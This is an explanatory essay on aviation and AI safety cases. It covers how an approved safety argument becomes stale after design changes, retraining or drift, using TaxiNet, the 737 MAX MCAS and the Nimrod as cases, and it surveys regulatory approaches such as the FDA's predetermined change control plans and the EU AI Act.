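# Static safety arguments for systems that change after certification

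## What a safety case contains and what approval fixes

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that people can use a system safely enough for a particular purpose and in particular conditions. Developers and operators write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, offshore oil platforms, military aircraft and self-driving cars. "Assurance case" is the broader term, which also covers arguments about other properties, such as security. The author usually finishes the case before the system enters service, and an authority reads it and decides whether to permit operation. After approval, the system, its users and its environment keep changing, but the argument changes only if somebody revises it. An argument that was correct at approval can therefore stop matching the system in use.

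Until 1974, British law dealt with workplace safety mostly through piecemeal rules for each industry, which lawmakers wrote in response to accidents. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* describes how that approach gave way to one in which operators argue for the safety of their own activities. One turning point was the 1988 fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, which killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry led to 1992 regulations requiring safety cases offshore.

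Writers divide the contents of a safety case in slightly different ways. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, names a claim, the evidence, and a structured argument that the evidence is enough to establish the claim. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, add context, meaning the basis on which the argument stands, including its assumptions. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, propose safety cases for the most capable AI models and call much the same thing "scope". In their sketch of such a case, the scope includes a limit on how much the model can change. The developer allows a margin for a year of better prompting and tooling and for some further training, and has to write a new case once the model has used up that margin.

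The steps of a safety case's argument are what Rushby calls inductive, meaning that each gives strong reason to believe a claim but does not prove it. Someone therefore has to judge whether the remaining doubt is tolerable, and that judgement depends on what was known about the system at the time.

### Goal Structuring Notation

Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram because it is hard to see in prose which claim depends on which piece of evidence. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), one of the two widely used notations, originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. Its current definition is the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021).

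In GSN, a rectangle holds a goal, or claim. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which explains how smaller claims together support a larger one. A circle holds a solution, a reference to evidence such as a test report. A context box defines terms or limits the conditions in which a claim applies. An oval with the letter A holds an assumption, a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported. An oval with the letter J holds a justification, the author's reason for choosing a claim or strategy. Arrows with solid heads run from each claim to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run to contexts, assumptions and justifications. The diagram may not contain loops, since a claim in a loop would be supporting itself.

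In GSN, a context or assumption attached to a claim applies to the whole argument beneath that claim, and the author need not repeat it lower down. This matters when something changes, because a test report at the bottom of the diagram can depend on an assumption near the top that does not appear in the report. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group also warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish that the argument is true.

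### An aircraft that taxis itself

Boeing built TaxiNet, an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the runway centreline without a pilot, for a research programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. A neural network takes each image from a forward-facing camera on the wing and estimates the cross-track error (the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's direction and the runway's). A conventional controller turns these estimates into steering commands. Boeing did not intend the prototype for deployment, but researchers have used it as a case study for years, most recently in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025).

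*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) distinguishes two claims about this aircraft. The safety claim is that it does not veer off the sides of the runway, and the reliability claim is that it stays within 2 metres of the centreline. An aircraft 3 metres from the centreline violates the reliability claim but not the safety claim, though it has less room for the next error.

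A small GSN argument for the safety claim could look like this.

| Element | Statement | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim (G1) | The aircraft does not leave the side of the runway while it taxis itself. | The strategy and the three sub-claims |
| Context (C1) | Taxiing at up to 25 knots, between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., in clear, cloudy or rainy weather, with no crosswind. | None needed: it limits the claim |
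| Strategy (S1) | Follow the chain from camera to steering, then consider what happens when a link fails. | None needed: it explains the step |
| Sub-claim (G2) | The network's position estimates are accurate enough to steer by. | Taxi runs that compare the estimates with the true position |
| Sub-claim (G3) | With accurate estimates, the controller keeps the aircraft within 2 metres of the centreline. | Simulated runs in which the controller receives the true position |
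| Sub-claim (G4) | If the network or the controller fails, safeguards act before the aircraft reaches the edge. | Tests of each safeguard, including 32 flight tests of the one that disengages the network |
| Assumption (A1) | Camera images in service resemble the images used to train and test the network. | Nothing in the argument; airport weather records could make it plausible |
| Assumption (A2) | Something hides the centreline markings in no more than one taxi operation in twenty. | Nothing in the argument; runway surveys could make it plausible |

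The stated context limits what the argument above covers. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) lists night-time and crosswinds among the situations that autonomous taxiing has to handle. The argument covers neither, so an operator who taxis the aircraft at night or in a crosswind has no safety case for doing so, however well the aircraft performs.

Published tests give some idea of how strong the evidence would be. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System with VerifAI* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) reports about 4,000 runs of TaxiNet in a flight simulator, with the aircraft starting up to 8 metres off the centreline. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in ten seconds and then stay there. It did so in 55.2 percent of the runs and left the runway in 9.1 percent. When the team replayed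 the failures with the true position in place of the network's estimates, every run met the requirement. This is good support for the claim about the controller, at least in simulation, and it shows that the network's estimates caused the failures.

The claim about the network is much less well supported. Retraining raised the success rate to 86 percent and cut departures from the runway to 0.5 percent of runs. The simulated starts were more awkward than those of ordinary taxiing, but Fremont and colleagues call a 14 percent failure rate clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system. Treating TaxiNet as an approved system means imagining a later network with a far better record.

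The two assumptions guard against failures that occurred in the same tests. On clear afternoons, the network became erratic as the aircraft's shadow moved across the camera image, and this stopped when the team switched off shadows in the simulator. The original network also steered the aircraft off the pavement about 1,450 metres down the runway, where a crossing runway interrupts the markings.

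### Bow-tie diagrams and their numbers

A GSN diagram shows why somebody should believe a claim, but not how an accident would unfold. For that, safety engineers use a bow-tie diagram, which has causes on the left, a single hazard in the middle and harmful consequences on the right. Lines fan out from the hazard on both sides, giving the diagram its name. Safeguards that interrupt the sequence, called barriers, are drawn on the lines.

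Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, draw a bow-tie for the taxiing aircraft at dusk, in low visibility, at 25 knots on a wet runway. It has two causes: a controller fault that steers the aircraft away from the line, and markings that the camera cannot see. Either can lead to the hazard, which is that the aircraft strays further from the centreline than its limit allows. The consequence is a lateral runway excursion, meaning that the aircraft leaves the side of the runway. Four barriers stand between the causes and the hazard:

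- runtime monitoring
- a switch to a backup when the controller fails
- redundancy
- "perception failover", which disengages the neural network when its estimates go wrong

The fifth barrier, emergency braking, comes after the hazard, when the aircraft is already too far from the line but still on the pavement.

Each part of the diagram can have a number, though those in Denney and Pai are only illustrative. Barrier integrity is the probability that a safeguard works when it is needed. If perception failover succeeds in 24 of 32 flight tests, its estimated integrity is 24/32, or 0.75. Denney and Pai put the probability of hidden markings, one of the causes, at 0.05, which is the "one in twenty" in the second assumption. A risk model combines the cause probabilities and barrier integrities to calculate the probability of the excursion.

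Engineers compare that probability with the target level of safety, the highest acceptable probability of a given harm per unit of operation. For the taxiing aircraft, Denney and Pai set this target at 10⁻⁶, or one lateral excursion per million taxi operations. The top claim in the table is worded as an absolute, which no evidence could support, but evidence can at least bear on the claim once a target is attached.

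A safety performance indicator ties such a claim to measurements in service. It consists of a measured quantity, a threshold and an exposure, which is the period or number of operations the count covers. For perception failover, the indicator is at most two failed disengagements in ten taxi operations. An indicator for the excursion itself would need a million operations before its count was informative, so indicators on the barriers provide useful evidence much sooner.

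Indicators can also raise false alarms. Suppose every operation calls on the failover and it works, as tested, three times in four. The binomial distribution then gives about a 47 percent chance of three or more failures in ten operations, which would breach this indicator even though the barrier had not deteriorated. Anyone using the indicator in practice would want to measure it over more than ten operations.

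### What the authority accepts

When an authority approves the taxiing aircraft, it accepts four things together. The first is a configuration, meaning this network with these parameters, this camera in this position, this controller and these safeguards. Kelly and McDermid take the idea from engineering practice, where a configuration is all the parts and the relationships between them at a given time, and apply it to the safety argument as well. The second is an operating environment, which the context and assumptions describe. The third is a level of risk. In Denney and Pai's example, the risk of an excursion is "medium" without the barriers and "low" with them, and they take the low level as the one approved. The fourth is a body of evidence, all of it about that configuration in that environment. The configuration and the level of risk form the approved baseline, against which people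 can later compare the system in service.

Approval documents record the safety argument as it stood at the time of the decision. The Military Aviation Authority distinguishes the safety case, which is supposed to last as long as the aircraft, from the safety case report, which sets out the argument and summarises the evidence at one point in time. According to its manual, commercial aviation divides the argument between the manufacturer, which covers the design, the maintenance organisation, which covers the upkeep, and the airline, which covers the operation. The manual explains that this works because commercial flying takes place in a "clearly defined, stable and well-understood context". It is reasonable to rely on a fixed argument under those conditions. Military flying is much more varied, and the Authority asks for a single case with one owner.

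How long the approved configuration lasts depends partly on when the system learns. TaxiNet's developers trained its network in advance and then fixed it, so the same image will produce the same estimate next year as it does today. Other systems keep adjusting their parameters in operation as data arrive. Within days, such a system may no longer be running the network that the authority approved, and Asaadi and colleagues point out that this kind of change can invalidate a safety case the authority has already accepted.

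A fixed network changes only when its developers replace or retrain it, so they know when it has changed. But the new network may not be better. When Fremont and colleagues gave a retrained version of TaxiNet extra training on images of the runway intersection, its overall success rate fell from 82 to 73 percent.

### "Static" describes the practice more than the rules

The written rules all require operators to maintain the safety case after filing it. Lord Cullen wrote that safety cases "should not be seen as a one-off exercise". Britain's 1994 railway regulations required whoever had prepared a safety case to revise it "whenever it is appropriate", and Kelly and McDermid quote a similar requirement for military software. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) requires contractors to keep their safety analysis consistent with the design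 and to update their record of hazards throughout the contract.

Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, describe traditional assurance cases as static: people build them at design time to win approval and expect to update them rarely. On the traditional view, an argument that has to change after operation begins was invalid from the start. Kelly and McDermid see revision as almost inevitable even if nobody changes the system, because the first version of the argument relies on predictions of how the equipment and its operators will behave, and experience will contradict some of them. Their view is more realistic for a system like TaxiNet, whose developers learned about the shadow only by running it.

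Cârlan, Gallina and Soima reviewed the research on safety case maintenance and found that standards in several industries recommend updating the case after every change but give no specific guidance on how. Companies still update their cases by hand, which is expensive and prone to error.

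## How an accepted argument becomes stale

A safety argument that an authority has accepted becomes stale when it no longer matches the system, its use, its environment or current knowledge. The top claim may still be true. An aircraft with a stale argument could be as safe as it was at approval, or safer, but the argument is no longer a good reason to think so.

### Five routes

The argument for the taxiing aircraft can go stale in five ways, and each damages a different part of it first.

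Engineers may change the design, for example by fitting a controller that steers more sharply so that the aircraft gets back to the centreline sooner. The claim about the controller (G3) loses its support first, because all the simulated runs behind it used the old controller. The new one may well stay within 2 metres too, but nobody has shown that it does. The change can also weaken parts of the argument that the engineers never thought about. If the network gives a wrong estimate, the sharper controller carries the aircraft to the edge of the runway sooner, so the safeguards in G4 have less time to act than they had in their tests.

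Developers may retrain the network, or the network may adapt by itself in service. The claim about the network's accuracy (G2) then fails first, because the taxi runs that support it tested a network that is no longer on the aircraft. The design documents may not show the change. Asaadi and colleagues simulated several versions of the taxiing network that shared the same architecture, with about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters, and differed only in the weather, time of day and other conditions in which developers had collected the training images. A retrained network can also pass its tests and still be worse in conditions that the tests left out. This has happened with some updates to AI chatbots.

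Operators may relax a safeguard. Denney and Pai give the example of an operator who wants each aircraft to spend less time on the runway. The operator might let the network keep steering a little longer after its estimates go wrong, or let the aircraft stray further before anything intervenes, because this seems harmless on a large runway in clear, dry weather. The claim about the safeguards (G4) fails first. The 32 flight tests of the failover don't show how well it works with a later trigger, and the aircraft can now enter states that the approved argument ruled out.

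The environment may change while the aircraft stays the same. Paint wears off, tyre rubber builds up over the markings, or the airline starts flying to an airport with more snow. The first element to fail is assumption A2, that the markings are hidden in no more than one taxi operation in twenty. The test reports on the safeguards are still accurate, but the probability of an excursion depends on how often the safeguards have to act as well as how reliably they do.

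Finally, new knowledge may defeat an assumption even though nothing physical has changed. An engineer could reasonably have thought that training images from clear afternoons were enough to prepare TaxiNet for clear afternoons, until simulator runs revealed the network's trouble with shadows. The runs cast doubt on assumption A1, that images in service resemble the ones used in training and testing. The discovery did not make the aircraft more dangerous, but it gave anyone who knew of it less reason to accept the argument.

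### Why nobody can tell from the document

None of these events changes the safety case itself. Its diagram stays the same, and its references still lead to genuine reports of tests that produced the stated results. A2 is not linked to any measurement that could show its figure to be wrong, so its oval reads "no more than one taxi operation in twenty" whether the true figure is one in fifty or one in five.

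The people who know about a change are often not the people who maintain the safety argument. Ground staff know the state of the paint, the airline knows when it changed the failover's trigger, and the software team knows which network is on the aircraft. Any of them could warn the people who maintain the argument if they knew it depended on what they had changed, but usually they have never read it.

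Regulators have a similar difficulty. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform after Boeing 737* reports a finding by the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, relies on manufacturers to say which changes to an older model are significant. If a manufacturer leaves one out, the FAA's engineers have little reason to look for it.

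A safety argument can become stale without anything going wrong in operation, so the operator may see no sign of the problem. Denney and Pai note that a system can perform better than before, with no visible effect on safety, even though parts of its safety argument have become invalid.

### Practical drift and environment drift

Practical drift is a gradual rise in risk as operating practice departs from what the authority approved, with no visible harm at first. Denney and Pai distinguish it from operating environment drift, which comes from changes outside the system's boundary, such as worn runway markings. Practical drift comes from changes inside the boundary, such as a later trigger for the failover. A redesign or a retrained network is also a change inside the boundary, but somebody usually decides on it at a known date. Practical drift can build up through many small choices, none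 of which looks like a change to the system.

The kind of drift affects what an operator can do. An airline that has relaxed a safeguard can restore the old setting or gather evidence that the new one is acceptable. It cannot repaint a runway it doesn't own, so it has to revise the assumption about markings, add a safeguard or stop taxiing automatically at that airport. The same incident can be a sign of either kind of drift. If the failover fails on a runway whose markings are hidden, the failure is evidence about both how reliable the failover is and how often the markings are hidden.

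A run without accidents is very weak evidence that the risk of a rare accident has not changed, although operators often rely on it. Suppose relaxed safeguards raise the probability of a runway excursion from one in a million taxi operations to one in 100,000. A fleet that makes 10,000 taxi operations a year would still have about a 90 percent chance of finishing the year without an excursion, compared with 99 percent before the change. At the higher risk, the fleet would need about 300,000 operations, or thirty years, to have a 95 percent chance of at least one excursion.

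Having several safeguards makes the rise in risk harder to see, because when one acts too late, another usually prevents an accident. The benefit is immediately obvious, since more aircraft can use the runway. Each uneventful month makes relaxing another safeguard look reasonable. Denney and Pai compare this to keeping up with traffic that is exceeding the speed limit, which is not always unsafe but is generally riskier. They stress that the operators are making a trade-off, not trying to subvert safety. In their worked example, relaxing one safeguard leaves the aircraft in its approved risk category, but relaxing a second raises the risk above the target, even if no one has seen an accident.

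This explains well how risk can rise unnoticed, but the taxiing example is hypothetical. The official inquiries into two aircraft provide more useful evidence of what happens to real safety arguments.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The safety argument for the Boeing 737 MAX became stale before the FAA had finished certifying the aircraft. In American certification, the nearest equivalent to a safety case is the system safety assessment, in which the manufacturer works out how a system could fail, rates how bad each failure would be, and shows that the serious ones are sufficiently unlikely.

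The system at issue was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function of the flight control computer. Boeing had mounted larger engines further forward and higher on the MAX, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high relative to the oncoming air. In that situation, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. It read the nose's angle to the airflow from one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

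*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) gives the most detailed account of how MCAS changed. In the original design, MCAS acted only at high speed, in manoeuvres that airline passengers would not normally experience, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing's test pilots then found that the aircraft handled poorly close to a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign that allowed MCAS to act at low speeds as well. Boeing's internal requirements sheet of the same date gives the new limit as 2.5 degrees, just over four times the old one. The FAA certified the aircraft on 8 March 2017.

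That change affected the argument. In 2019, the FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, to review the certification. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), describes an assumption that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds if MCAS activated by mistake. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabiliser a little over 1 degree in that time, which a pilot should have been able to overcome.

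At that rate, a single activation under the original limit would have stopped by itself after about 2.2 seconds, having moved the stabiliser 0.6 degrees, however slowly the pilot reacted. Under the new limit, it could continue for just over nine seconds, so the safety argument depended far more on the same assumption about pilots.

Boeing's hazard rating also mattered because it determined how much further work the company had to do. Indonesia's accident investigators found that Boeing had rated unintended stabiliser movement by MCAS as "Major" in normal flight, which did not oblige it to analyse the failure more rigorously (KNKT, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report*, 2019, quoted by AirInsight). According to AirlineRatings, the investigators also noted that, because of the rating, Boeing did not test the full 2.5 degrees of movement in a flight simulator or consider repeated mistaken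 activations. The House Committee adds that the rating was not severe enough to require a second sensor.

### What the FAA knew, and when

The table sets the main events beside what reached the FAA.

| Date | What Boeing did | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| June 2013 | Staff agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to the existing speed trim system. One wrote that presenting it as new might mean "greater certification and training impact". | Early briefings contained limited information about MCAS and presented it as a modification of speed trim. |
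| 30 March 2016 | Managers approved the redesign. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. | The official who granted the request did not know about the redesign. |
| Second half of 2016 | Boeing continued to update MCAS during certification flight tests. | FAA test pilots learned that MCAS had become more powerful. |
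| November 2016 | Boeing submitted its safety assessment of the stabiliser. | The FAA accepted it in December and delegated approval to Boeing employees authorised to act on the FAA's behalf. |
| January 2017 | Boeing submitted a revised safety assessment of the flight control computer's functions. | The FAA rejected the revision because it needed corrections, and delegated approval of the corrected version at the same time. |

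The House Committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about the redesign when he sent his request.

The inquiries agree that the documents no longer matched the aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe how MCAS now worked at low speeds. Many documents were revisions of ones for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered among them. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, and the details, including important assumptions, were in Boeing's internal sheets. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data* (2020) reports that the Inspector General found Boeing had submitted no certification documents on the modifications to MCAS.

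Boeing disputes that it hid the change. It told the House Committee that it had repeatedly informed the FAA that MCAS could now operate at low speeds, and that FAA staff had watched the expanded system work during flight tests. This is compatible with the other findings. According to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS in original*, FAA test pilots knew about the greater power, but the FAA engineer who reviewed the safety assessment did not. The people who knew that the assessment was out of date worked elsewhere in the agency.

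The Nation's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds* reports that some of the flight tests in late 2016 used the older, less powerful version of MCAS, because Boeing was still updating it. Evidence from those flights therefore did not cover the more powerful version that later carried passengers.

Some of Boeing's engineers also misunderstood the system. In June 2016, one asked what would happen if the sensor reading was faulty, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. The aircraft then spent seventeen months in passenger service without a fatal accident that might have revealed the problem. Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, MCAS responded to a faulty reading by repeatedly pushing the nose down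 instead of shutting down.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought an up-to-date assessment would have made a difference. In the reviewers' view, if the FAA's technical staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded a separate paper on its unusual use of the stabiliser. That paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise and lower the nose. This judgement was made in hindsight, but it is fairly persuasive because it comes from specialists at many authorities and identifies a particular hazard.

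The House Committee's account is more openly critical of Boeing. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, so readers may want to discount its judgements about motive, but it agrees with the technical review about the outdated documents. In Boeing's favour, it also reports that the FAA drafted a review of its MCAS certification after the Lion Air crash and found gaps in the information it had received but no breaches of its rules. If that is right, a manufacturer could comply with the rules while its safety assessment no longer described the aircraft.

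### Weaknesses that were there from the start

The redesign explains only part of what was wrong with the MAX assessment. The Joint Authorities Technical Review looked for research behind the FAA's guidance on how quickly pilots recognise and react to a malfunction, and found none. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer times, even when the pilots were expecting the event. Boeing also had contrary evidence. In November 2012, more than three years before the redesign, one of its test pilots took over ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic".

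The four-second figure combines one second for recognising a problem with three for reacting to it. The three-second part goes back at least to 1968 and may have been reasonable then, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Autopilots have since become much more reliable, and the reviewers doubted that pilots still watch them so closely. If they are right, the assumption was already stale when Boeing used it, and the MAX assessment was weak on this point from the beginning.

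The reviewers also questioned a step in the calculation. The assessment had to show that a hazardous MCAS failure had a probability of no more than 10⁻⁷. Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by 10⁻³, to account for how likely the aircraft was to be flying in the relevant conditions, so the failure itself could have a probability as high as 10⁻⁴. Boeing had taken the 10⁻³ from guidance on choosing flight tests, which the reviewers did not think was meant for this purpose. No later change to the aircraft caused this problem, and keeping the assessment up to date would not have fixed it.

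### The RAF's Nimrod

The safety case for the RAF's Nimrod is a clearer example of an argument that was unsound from the start. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling. All fourteen people on board died. The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

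Haddon-Cave concluded that escaped fuel had most likely ignited on a hot-air duct in a bay beside one of the fuel tanks. He traced the danger to three design decisions. The manufacturers fitted one duct in about 1969, added another that connected to it in about 1979, and installed permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling in about 1989. The later modifications would have made a good safety case for the original aircraft stale, but the RAF had no such document. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team prepared the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005, more than a decade after the last of these changes, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

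The safety case was meant to identify hazards of exactly this kind, but it missed this one. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for thirty years, and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. When BAE Systems handed over its part of the work, it had left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and about 30 percent "unclassified". Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and thought a careful one would have prevented the accident.

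The team that prepared the Nimrod safety case trusted the aircraft's long flying record too much, much as the operator of the taxiing aircraft could trust a run of years without incident. Thirty years of flying is good evidence about common failures but much weaker evidence about a rare fire that depends on fuel escaping next to a hot duct, so it did not justify skipping the analysis.

### Stale or never sound

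These cases support a distinction between an argument that went stale and one that was never sound. A stale argument was sound given the system and the knowledge of the time. To update it, somebody has to find the claims that the change affects, replace their evidence and check that the rest still holds. An argument that was never sound did not justify its conclusion even when the authority accepted it. Revising only the part that an accident has exposed is not enough, because the other parts came from the same poor work. The Nimrod's safety case needed replacing, since correcting the entry for the hot-air duct would still have left the document full of open and unclassified hazards.

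An accident does not by itself show whether the safety argument had gone stale. Suppose a taxiing aircraft leaves the pavement where a crossing runway interrupts the markings. The argument had gone stale if the airport built the crossing after approval, but it was never sound if the crossing was already there and nobody had tested the aircraft on it. The argument could even have been sound and up to date, because a target of one excursion per million operations allows for an occasional excursion.

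To find out, investigators need to know what the system was like when the argument was accepted, what evidence its authors had then, and what they could have discovered with reasonable care. This is another reason to keep old versions of a safety case and a record of the configuration each one describes.

New knowledge makes it harder to tell whether an argument has become stale or was never sound. It is fairer to ask whether a careful author would have found the problem than whether the problem already existed, because any argument can contain an error that nobody could have known about. TaxiNet's difficulty with shadows existed before anybody discovered it, and a careful author would arguably have found it, since a few thousand runs in an ordinary flight simulator were enough to reveal it.

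The MAX assessment had both kinds of fault. It needed updating for the 2.5-degree limit, but an engineer could have done that and still kept the four-second assumption. A thorough update might have exposed the assumption, because the redesign made the pilot's reaction time matter much more. After the crashes, Boeing began changing MCAS to rely on both sensors. One faulty sensor should then be much less likely to trigger MCAS by mistake, so the safety argument depends less on how fast a pilot can react.

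## Fixing the approved system and re-approving changes

The simplest way to keep a safety argument from going out of date is to stop the system from changing. An authority approves one configuration, the operator runs only that configuration, and anyone who wants to change it asks the authority first. Denney and colleagues describe this as the traditional position. They also describe its harshest consequence, which is that an argument that needs updating after operation was invalid to begin with.

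A static safety argument can remain valid through ordinary variation in weather, wear and use because a careful author writes it for the worst conditions that the system could credibly meet. If experience later contradicts the argument, the author's worst case was already too mild on the day of approval.

### Arguing from the worst case

The taxiing aircraft gives some idea of how demanding such an argument would be. Its target is at most one runway excursion per million taxi operations. This calculation ignores controller faults and assumes that hidden markings are the only possible cause. If the markings are hidden in one operation in twenty, as assumption A2 states, the safeguards together can fail at most once in every 50,000 times the aircraft needs them (1/20 × 1/50,000 = 1/1,000,000).

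An author could drop A2 and assume that the markings are always hidden, so that no change in the paint could make the argument stale. But the safeguards would then have to fail no more than once in a million times, instead of once in 50,000, and proving that would take twenty times as much testing. Engineers need about 3N trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that a failure rate is below one in N, so they would need three million trials instead of 150,000.

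Narrowing the context takes less work. The safety case could allow the aircraft to taxi itself only on runways whose markings someone inspected that morning. The aircraft would be less useful, and the argument would depend on the inspections taking place, but an enforceable rule would replace a guess about the condition of the markings.

Both methods work only for conditions that the author has thought of. An author who planned for the worst possible paint would still have missed the afternoon shadows that confused TaxiNet. The traditional position treats any such gap as a fault in the original argument. This leaves authors no excuse for convenient assumptions, such as Boeing's assumption that pilots would react within four seconds. But it goes too far as a general claim, because even a careful author cannot cover a condition that nobody has discovered.

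### What a fixed configuration makes clear

Fixing the system has practical merits even if that claim is too strong. Everyone knows who can permit a change of network and, because only one network is approved, which one should be on the aircraft.

Responsibility is also easier to work out after an accident. If the aircraft runs off the runway while using the approved network in the approved conditions, the manufacturer and the authority have to explain why the argument was wrong. If the airline had changed the failover's trigger without permission, the airline has to explain the change.

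The 737 MAX case is a reason to apply the rule more strictly. A reviewer who checked Boeing's assessment against the actual configuration would have had a good chance of noticing that the assessment did not properly describe the stronger MCAS.

### Fixed models in medicine, aviation and road vehicles

Many regulators start from this position. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged in use. A manufacturer generally has to send the FDA a new submission before making a significant change.

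Aviation authorities distinguish models that have finished learning from models that have not. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that developers train beforehand and freeze at approval, but not those that keep learning in service. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and treats their assurance as different problems. TaxiNet's network is learned AI, which is the easier kind to assure.

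Road vehicles receive software updates throughout their lives, so regulators could not freeze the approved software. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, instead requires the manufacturer to run an audited process for managing updates. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer has to determine whether it affects any system that the vehicle's approval covers, and record the answer. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer goes back to the approval authority. Otherwise, it can release the update itself.

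### Modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's main duties concern "high-risk" systems. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. As *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains, the provider needs a new assessment after any "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

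Changes that the provider set out in advance, in the technical documentation for the first assessment, do not count as substantial. This exception matters most for systems that keep learning, because without it every adjustment might need a new assessment. The Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. A provider could list each change with its tests or write only that it will retrain the model from time to time, and it is unclear how much detail between these two is enough.

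These rules do not yet bind providers of high-risk systems. EU legislators postponed them in July 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products.

The amendment exempts machinery from direct application of the AI Act and lets the European Commission add AI requirements under machinery law instead. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) describes the EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. An outside body must assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour", but neither the Machinery Regulation nor the AI Act defines that phrase. A component that learns continuously in service presumably qualifies, but it is less clear whether one that its manufacturer retrains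 every year does.

Aircraft remain under aviation law. The AI Act's *Article 108*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, connects the Act to aviation law and concerns the detailed rules the Commission makes for AI safety components in aviation. An airline that wanted to retrain a taxiing network would therefore look to aviation rules, not the AI Act's definition of substantial modification, to find out whether it needed a new approval.

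### A predetermined change plan, step by step

Re-approving every change is slow, and developers of AI systems often know in advance that they will want to retrain them. A predetermined change plan lets the authority approve such changes together with the original system. The FDA's version, the predetermined change control plan, is the most developed. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. The FDA finalised its guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. The reissued guidance has the same three components. Brown and Szewczyk note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that it includes a decision flowchart and example scenarios.

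The manufacturer begins with a description of modifications. In its 2024 text, the FDA asks for a limited number of specific changes, with a reason for each. The manufacturer states how often it expects to make them, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether every device will receive the same change or each hospital will get its own version. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

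Next comes the modification protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It has four parts:

- **Data management:** how the manufacturer will collect new data, and how it will keep the test data separate from the data used for training.
- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change, and what will prompt a retraining, such as a certain quantity of new data.
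- **Performance evaluation:** the measures, statistical tests and pass marks. The protocol has to state that the manufacturer will not release a change that fails.
- **Update procedures:** how the new version will reach users, what the manufacturer will tell them, and how it will monitor the device afterwards.

In the last component, the impact assessment, the manufacturer compares the original device with versions that each include one of the changes, and discusses the benefits and risks, including bias. The manufacturer also explains why the planned tests are enough to keep the device safe, how one change could affect another, and the combined effect of all the changes.

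A plan like this extends the approved baseline from one configuration to a family of them. The description of modifications defines the limits of the family, the protocol specifies the evidence each member will need, and the impact assessment contains the argument that this evidence will be sufficient. The FDA reviews the plan before any later version exists.

### A permitted change and an excluded one

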